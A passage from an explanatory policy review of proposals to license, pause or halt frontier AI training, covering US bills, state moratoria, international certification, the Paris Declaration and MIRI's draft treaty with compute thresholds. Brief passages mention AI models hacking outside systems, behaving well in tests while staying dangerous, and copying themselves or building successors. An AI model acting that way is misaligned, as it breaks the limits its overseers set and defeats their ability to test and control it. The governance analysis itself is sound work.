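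Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals, each of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the only one with a full licensing system, which would apply to the release of models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

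The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a power to pause. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use its powers to ban fully automated AI research. Limiting capability growth to zero would be a pause, though a court might doubt that Congress meant to allow one.

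Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the world's AI computing capacity would have grown roughly eightfold at the rate Goldstein reports. But the Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make sure developers could obey such an order by requiring them to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

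Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence has a more drastic aim than any of these. Nobody can test a model for superintelligence before it exists, so a regulator would have to forbid something observable in advance, such as training runs above a compute threshold. The ban would then need much the same inspectors and records as a licensing system.

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two would restrict development itself, whereas *Policy on the AI Exponential* mainly proposed a power to block or reverse releases. Between the two essays, Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker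 than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The principles will matter only if Anthropic supports a bill that contains them.

American states may act before the federal government does. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. On 7 December, California legislators introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, a state moratorium could cover much of the country's frontier AI development.

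A federal law could override state laws on AI development. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June that led to the FRONTIER Act, would block them for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework proposed by then, but thinks this clause makes it harmful on balance. The three December bills would all let stronger state laws stand.

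### Hidden work and dependent evaluators

A licence for internal use is hard to enforce because the evidence stays inside the company. The same chips can serve customers and train a secret model, and a developer could describe a large run as several small experiments. Employees would often know about the deception. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A licensing law would therefore need to protect whistleblowers and let them go straight to the regulator.

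The choice of evaluator also matters. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers hire their own verifiers, although the government licenses the verifiers and they must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A verifier that depends on a handful of customers has a reason not to upset them. Aviation, which Amodei takes as a model, has had this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

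Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but national regulators, like the UN, would struggle to match the companies' pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed pre-release test would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The institute adds that, with about five frontier laboratories to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private evaluators. If an understaffed regulator misses a deadline, the law could either let the company proceed, which weakens the test, or make it wait, which creates a pause that nobody has decided on.

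### Relocation and open-weight models

A developer that could not get a licence might train its model abroad. A law can reduce this risk by binding companies wherever they work and by attaching conditions to chip exports. Such a law is less effective against founders who start again in another country. Manus, an AI agent company, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A frontier laboratory is harder to move because it needs gigawatts of electricity and a very large number of chips, but new data centres in the Gulf states are making such a move easier.

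Suspension works on a model that runs on the company's own servers, as the Anthropic case showed, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A licensing system would have to decide whether to approve an open-weight model before it is published, and assume that other people will remove the safeguards and train the model further. It also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that local companies then use.

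### Captured regulators, courts and the military

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The risk is high in AI because the companies employ most of the experts, write many of the tests and can afford to lobby. They can also shape the law before any agency exists by drafting bills, as Anthropic has done. The FRONTIER Act's July version would have government auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. These reports might reveal capture, but Congress would have to act on them.

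The courts could delay or weaken a licence requirement. Anthropic has been fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", and a company facing a ban on its main product would have more reason to sue. American courts are also wary of rules that require permission to publish. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption code unlawfully restricted free speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. A similar challenge would be most likely to succeed against a licence requirement for publishing open weights, because a limit on how much computation a company may perform looks less like a restriction on speech.

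A government may also not want to stop a company it regards as a national asset. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, two days after China and later than most other countries. Trump has promised "whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI. Under a president with that aim, a licensing agency could have all the legal powers it needed and still never refuse an application.

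Military projects are harder still to cover. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never licensed the navy's reactors. If a pause also exempted military projects, a government could stop its companies' frontier work and hire their researchers for a secret programme. The legislature could require the armed forces to follow the same limit under a separate inspector with security clearance, but foreign governments would have little reason to trust that inspector.

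### The dispute over licensing

Critics of licensing doubt that regulators can know enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that officials lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control. Amodei found these objections persuasive in 2023 and 2024, when rules might have missed the real dangers, but now thinks the risks are visible enough for binding tests. That answers the objection for cyberattacks, since evaluators can measure a model's ability to carry them out, but it is less convincing for loss of control, because a model might behave well in tests and still be dangerous.

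Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that falling costs would let too many developers build capable models for regulators to police. They also thought licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. High thresholds meet part of this criticism, since a start-up spending less than $1 billion would escape the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act. As training gets cheaper, though, the regulator must either extend the rules to smaller developers or let them build models that it once thought dangerous. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2023 that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models, but rules on use would not help against a model that causes harm inside the laboratory.

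The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse by politicians. It imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access to the best models, or approving the products of a company in which the president's family has invested. It still wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but a dangerous training run could finish if a court suspended a stop order while it heard the case.

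The Foundation for American Innovation favours a narrower system, in which the state licenses the verifiers and intervenes only when catastrophe is imminent. Companies could then do ordinary work without waiting for permission, which could take a long time. Amodei writes that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process, and a frontier AI licence that took even one year would amount to a pause. But for those who want a pause, waiting for imminent danger is the wrong rule, because a company may not recognise a dangerous model until the model has already copied itself or helped to build a successor.

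Opponents also argue that national licensing punishes only the countries that adopt it. American licensing rules would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, nor would Chinese rules bind OpenAI, so each government would have to trust that the other's regulator was refusing applications too.

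## How could national licences be joined into an international system?

Governments could more easily rely on each other's AI regulators if an outside body audited those regulators. Under jurisdictional certification, this body certifies states that regulate their AI developers adequately, and certified states restrict trade with uncertified ones. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They designed it to make AI development safer, not to stop it, so a pause would need additional rules.

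### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards and audit states against them. To earn a certificate, a state might have to license three things:

1. Models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe each training run to the regulator in advance, including the hardware.
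2. Companies that do large amounts of training. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have obeyed earlier rules.
3. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would account for every chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed companies.

Under the suggested figures, a data centre small enough to need no licence could train, within a month, a model that needs one. A chip like Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

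The IAIO would check a state's laws and how well its regulator enforces them, but only the regulator would deal with the companies. This would protect trade secrets, because international inspectors inside a leading laboratory might learn methods that rival governments want. Small countries without their own experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. The arrangement has a serious weakness for a pause, because IAIO auditors would see a country's data centres mainly through its regulator's records, which a cheating government could falsify.

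Trade restrictions would make the certificate valuable. Certified states would refuse to buy products that relied on AI from uncertified states, or to sell those states chips and other inputs. They might also have to write both bans into law to keep their own certificates. Governments usually have to agree before they punish an offender, and each hopes that others will bear the cost. These bans would apply automatically unless governments agreed to exempt a state. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with trade or financial penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims. Trager and colleagues also think that world trade law permits the bans, because it has exceptions for safety and national security.

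Automatic bans would also make the system fragile. If a very large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it in AI, and some might prefer to leave too. The global minimum tax faced a similar problem. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits, and each country was to pass its own law. The United States did not adopt the rules, and Congress considered retaliatory taxes on countries that applied them to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted American multinationals from the main cross-border rules.

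### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but leaves flight bans to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own assessments of whether other states meet ICAO standards. When it downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines could no longer add flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation probably explain much of that improvement.

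The International Maritime Organization similarly audits states, and countries with ports enforce its standards by inspecting foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones. But a shipowner can escape a strict regulator by registering the ship in another country. Since 2022, hundreds of tankers carrying Russian oil have moved to lax registries or sailed under false flags. These tankers keep operating because buyers in India and China still take the oil.

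The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has had the clearest effect on national laws. It audits states' controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, and puts weak performers on a public "grey list" and the worst on a blacklist. Banks become warier of doing business in listed countries. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018, and Pakistan had to complete 34 reforms before it came off in 2022. During that time, Pakistani courts jailed Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

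The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, according to Trager and colleagues, who caution that nobody can measure money laundering itself well. The pressure has had the least effect on powerful states and on those with little left to lose. A 2016 evaluation found serious gaps in American rules on revealing who owns companies, but FATF did not put the United States on the grey list. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the blacklist without giving in.

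India and Pakistan needed foreign markets and could satisfy the auditors by hiring staff, changing laws and prosecuting offenders. A leading country would lose far more by giving up frontier AI, so the threat of lost trade would have to be much greater.

These systems are also slow. FATF normally gives a country a year to improve after a poor evaluation before listing it. A cheat could gain a decisive lead in that time, so an AI body would need the power to suspend a certificate within days. Governments could at least set up the body quickly, since 52 of them took only about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO.

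### A laboratory moves to a lax state

Suppose certified states agree to license no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. An American laboratory moves to an uncertified country, where a data centre with 100,000 chips is already running.

Certified states stop selling chips to that country. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a ban that Taiwan joined would cut off most new supplies. But the chips already there would keep working. If each is as fast as an H100, they can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than three times the limit. The ban would stop the laboratory from expanding but would come too late to prevent this run. Certified states could prevent it only by refusing large chip sales to any country that had not yet earned a certificate.

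The laboratory also loses access to cloud computing in certified states, where data centres may serve only licensed companies. It could still rent capacity through front companies and split the work among several providers. Each provider would have to report frontier training, but regulators in different countries would need to compare reports to notice that several small jobs were part of one large run.

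The laboratory's customers in certified states can no longer buy its products legally. If most large economies belong to the system, it loses most of its income. But software crosses borders much more easily than aircraft, and a customs officer cannot tell whether a banned model wrote a program or designed a drug. A laboratory with a rich backer might not need customers, because it could use the model to develop a successor. It could also publish the parameters, after which no import ban would keep the model out.

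Certified states could forbid their citizens to work on unlicensed training abroad, though Trager and colleagues do not propose this. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many engineers stopped work. A similar ban could deprive an unlicensed laboratory of important researchers, but it would not bind researchers from uncertified countries.

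The laboratory would probably fall behind within a few years without new chips, foreign income and some of its staff. But a pause requires stopping it within months, so the certified states would need to put pressure on the host government. Losing trade with those states would do less damage if the host were China, which has its own chipmakers and a huge home market.

### Shared tests and the network of institutes

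Governments could start with weaker links, such as mutual recognition, in which a regulator accepts another country's test results instead of repeating the tests. This saves developers time, but the shared results may be unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly alter a model's score. They also quote the UK AI Security Institute's warning that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Mutual recognition can also spread one regulator's mistake, as it did when other countries relied on the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX.

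Government AI institutes already run some tests together. They formed an international network in 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has no power to stop a developer.

### The Paris Declaration

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of those governments but adds four civil society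 groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration remained open to new signatories.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories made commitments in three areas:

1. **Testing.** Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
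2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and support independent testing "where appropriate". They will also have ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use".
3. **Warnings.** Signatories will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

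The declaration requires developers to have shutdown mechanisms, and it mentions pauses only as an example of these. A company must therefore be able to stop a training run, but it has no duty to do so at any particular point. Even so, this commitment covers training and internal use, which most national laws barely regulate.

The other terms are looser. Companies must meet safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and these could differ between countries. The text sets no penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that it lacks enforcement power. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale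 de l’IA* (2026).

### From common standards to a common pause

To pause together, countries would first have to forbid training above the same compute limit, because identical safety standards could still allow them all to continue frontier development. Proposed international thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Experts also disagree about whether to count only pretraining or later training as well.

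As algorithms improved, members would have to lower the limit together. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal for governments to meet at least once a year to do this, and another for revising the limit every couple of months. To choose the right figure, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best algorithms had become, but leading laboratories keep this secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate it from a model's training compute and test scores, without seeing the algorithms.

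The limit would also have to take effect everywhere on the same day, because a country that acted first would be stopping alone. Parliaments could pass their laws in advance and have them take effect once the IAIO had certified every state on an agreed list. Any state on that list could delay the pause, so the list should include only countries able to train frontier models. The laws would also have to stop training runs already under way, or every laboratory would have a reason to start its largest run just before the deadline.

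If the pause is to begin only when AI becomes dangerous enough, countries need to agree on what triggers it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of about a dozen companies. Many of these companies promise to halt deployment if a dangerous capability appears before they have safeguards for it, but each writes its own policy. The various types of threshold also have no universally accepted definitions, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

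Who can start a pause matters as much as what conditions the rules set for starting one. If any one regulator could halt training worldwide, a country that was behind might raise a false alarm to slow the leader, but if all regulators had to agree, the leader could refuse. Institutes from rival countries could instead run the same test on the same model, and the pause would start automatically if the model reached an agreed score. The countries would need a similar rule for ending the pause.

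National exemptions would be the hardest to remove. Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI, because companies lead the field and military arms control is slow. Many of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) exempt defence and national security from their AI rules. Under a pause, a government could move frontier work into a military project and still keep its certificate, unless members applied the limit to every run on their territory and allowed inspections of military data centres. Aviation and shipping offer no precedent for including the military, since ICAO's founding convention does not cover military aircraft and the main convention on ship safety exempts warships.

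## What would a treaty to halt frontier training say?

A dedicated treaty would give governments one limit, one starting date and one procedure for ending the pause, so they would not have to coordinate many national laws. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed draft, an agreement of 15 articles. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The draft first appeared in 2025, and in the July 2026 version they maintain that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The numbers in both versions are best guesses for negotiators to revise.

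### How large a training run could be

Article IV sorts training runs by their total compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the ceiling is less than 1 per cent of what leading developers now use. Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for ability, because nobody can measure ability in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a further uncertainty as the main reason for caution, which is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.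 A low ceiling also leaves a margin for improvements in algorithms before the agreement takes effect.

The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could forbid large modifications.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to submit its training code and let officials see its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in person and in writing, and either could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft had no list of approved techniques, and it counted a run as approved if the agency did not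 respond within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. The newer rule makes it harder for a dangerous run to get approved, but it would also let the United States or China hold up a harmless medical model at a Brazilian university.

### A register of chips

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Running efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find and that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

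Officials would track new chips from the factory to a declared building. Normally, only members could buy them. The newer draft also lets the governing council cap global yearly production of AI chips. The cap would address the problem in Gan's model, in which a joint pause weakens because chips keep accumulating.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its industry. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and accepted that a country that cheated could move faster.

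### How a fixed limit erodes

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a fixed legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study for the eight-month figure.

The best recent estimate is that progress is faster, with a year of better methods raising ability about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common scale of ability and compares their positions with their training compute and release dates. At constant compute, better methods raised ability by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.72) raises it by 0.168 units, so matching a year of better methods takes *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, or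 about six, times as much compute. For frontier models alone, the estimate is about nine times.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Halving time | What a fixed limit permits after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁶ does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83-fold | 8 months | 8 times as much | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 36 times as much | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 81 times as much | 2.1 years |

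At the sixfold rate, governments would have to cut the ceiling to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP after two years to keep the permitted level of ability constant. Sixteen unregistered H100s could reach that in 20 days. For the largest unregistered cluster to still need two years, it would have to shrink to less than half of one chip. Lowering the limits can therefore work for only a short time.

The true rate of improvement is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives estimates from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

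A pause might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two changes could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs more than small ones. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If that pattern continues, new methods will bring smaller gains once developers stop building larger models. But this is an extrapolation, and a single discovery can still matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

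### Which research the agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but think that a limit on compute cannot last without them. Article VIII would restrict four kinds of work:

1. Methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train.
2. Ways to spread a training run across many sites, or otherwise escape the limits.
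3. Advances in making AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would class each restricted project as either controlled, meaning that its government must monitor it, or banned. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft went further and restricted any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The newer text encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate models.

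The line between an application and a general method would be hard to draw. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train its scan-reading model with a tenth of the usual computation. The laboratory's purpose is allowed, but if the method also works for language models, publishing it would weaken the limit everywhere. The researchers might not know this until they had shared the method with colleagues. The draft provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries and lets officials redraw the categories, so in practice a committee would decide what is forbidden. Safety research would raise the same problem, since understanding better how a model works can also help people improve it. Article VIII does not expressly exempt such research.

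The United States has restricted ideas before. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle. Ideas about AI would be harder to restrict, because thousands of people already know the methods and companies use them in ordinary products. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work, so officials could at least keep track of those few hundred. Barnett points out that tracking them would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

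### What a limit on training misses

The draft caps further training of existing models, but the cap applies to each run separately. A developer could train an old model with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which needs no approval, and then train the resulting model with the same amount again. Negotiators would have to decide whether to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model.

A developer could also divide one large run among many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but it might be hard to notice. Barnett suggests also limiting the memory of unregistered clusters.

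The limit does not cover compute used to run a model, however heavy the use. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better when they can compute for longer. This does not change their parameters, so it is not training. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The draft lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues judged, as of August 2025, that those models could not substantially speed up work on superintelligence.

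That judgement may already be out of date, since Claude models now write most of Anthropic's code. Writing code is only part of research, but this shows that existing models can help to build their successors. Barnett thinks that once a model can help substantially to build its successors, governments must also control how people use it, even on small clusters. They could not rely on deleting it, because the parameters of the top open-weight models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some protection would remain if dangerous amounts of run-time compute were available only in large, registered data centres. Whether the agreement would be sufficient today therefore depends on what today's models can do when they run for a long time.

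### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council and could later admit others. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, other members would be elected to the remaining ten, and most decisions would need only a majority.

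Scher and colleagues moved power to the two countries partly because a small council can change the rules faster. In an urgent case the head of the technical body could change the compute limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore keep an old limit in place by withholding its approval. The veto prevents one country from relaxing the rules alone, but a fixed limit still permits more capable models as algorithms improve. A rule that lowered the limit automatically each year unless both countries objected would avoid this.

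Other members could only recommend amendments, and any amendment would bind them as soon as the council agreed to it. India or France might refuse to join an agreement that two other governments could rewrite. Under the earlier draft, every member had to accept an amendment or, if the council had recommended it, let 90 days pass without rejecting it. That protected small countries, but it also allowed any one of them to block a necessary change.

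Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, would be hard to include because China would not accept it as an equal party. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same kind of arrangement for chips.

### Military data centres

The limits in Article IV apply to governments as well as companies, with no exemption for armed forces. Sensitive sites, however, could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider this unfair.

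A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own bases. In the earlier draft, a majority of the 15 members could order one. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter than either draft, because blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections. Barnett warns that some governments may refuse to register military chips, and that a government with no secret programme would then struggle to prove that it has none.

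### What the world would give up

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, cost companies and investors money, and end the American lead. To reduce the loss, the technical body could permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine, unless a council member vetoed them. The earlier draft required a two-thirds vote of the council. Each permission would carry some risk, because a large model trained on medical research might also be good at programming or chemistry.

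A halt could also slow progress on safety. OpenAI once had a team that aimed to automate alignment research, and Anthropic has one now. Under a halt, such teams would have to work with existing models. Scher and colleagues reply that a system able to solve the hard problems might already be too dangerous to trust, and that companies have not published detailed plans for this approach. Amodei's objection that researchers could learn little from weak models is also somewhat weaker now, because the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023.

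The agreement would also require governments to gather chips into monitored buildings and keep track of researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse both powers. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. That may be a greater danger, but the new powers would still be unsafe. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards, though a government that wanted to abuse the system could ignore both.

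### Leaving the agreement

Both MIRI drafts would last indefinitely. A member could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests", a phrase from older arms treaties. During those 12 months it would have to export or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty that demands so much of a departing member. A government that left to race ahead on AI would want to keep its chips, so this clause would work only if the other members could enforce it.

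Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months, because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up while the members were still bound by it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period could lose their lead. The twelve-month proposal instead protects members from a country that leaves the agreement. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

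Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted the size of warships, as a precedent for numerical limits, but any member could end the treaty with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

### Three other designs

Other proposals would set different terms for the halt. In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose banning development above a much lower threshold. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would halt only models that fail an official assessment. Finke would begin with a pause of fixed length.

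| Design | Compute limit | What causes a halt | How the rules could loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Planning to exceed the limit | The United States and China agree |
| Global compute cap | 10²¹ FLOP | Planning to exceed the limit | Members review the limit at least once a year |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes set and revise it | The institutes find that a model's risk is unacceptable | The institutes accept the evidence of safety |
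| Finke's fixed pause | Negotiators choose it | Planning to exceed the limit during the first five years | Members accept conditions that a new body proposes, or the pause expires |

Sixteen H100s would reach Miotti and Wasil's limit in less than a day. Algorithms could therefore improve more before the limit became too high, but their treaty would also affect many more researchers and companies.

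The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would disrupt the least work. Safety institutes would examine each model above the threshold several times during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member state would have to pause the model's development. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. Unlike several similar proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

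The conditional treaty's effect would depend on whether officials must prove danger or developers must prove safety. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Under that standard, training would continue until officials could demonstrate danger. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to demonstrate safety, though they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. If the institutes applied this standard strictly, they could approve no model above the threshold, and the treaty would become an immediate pause. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, which is closer to Miotti and Wasil's standard, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

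### When could training restart?

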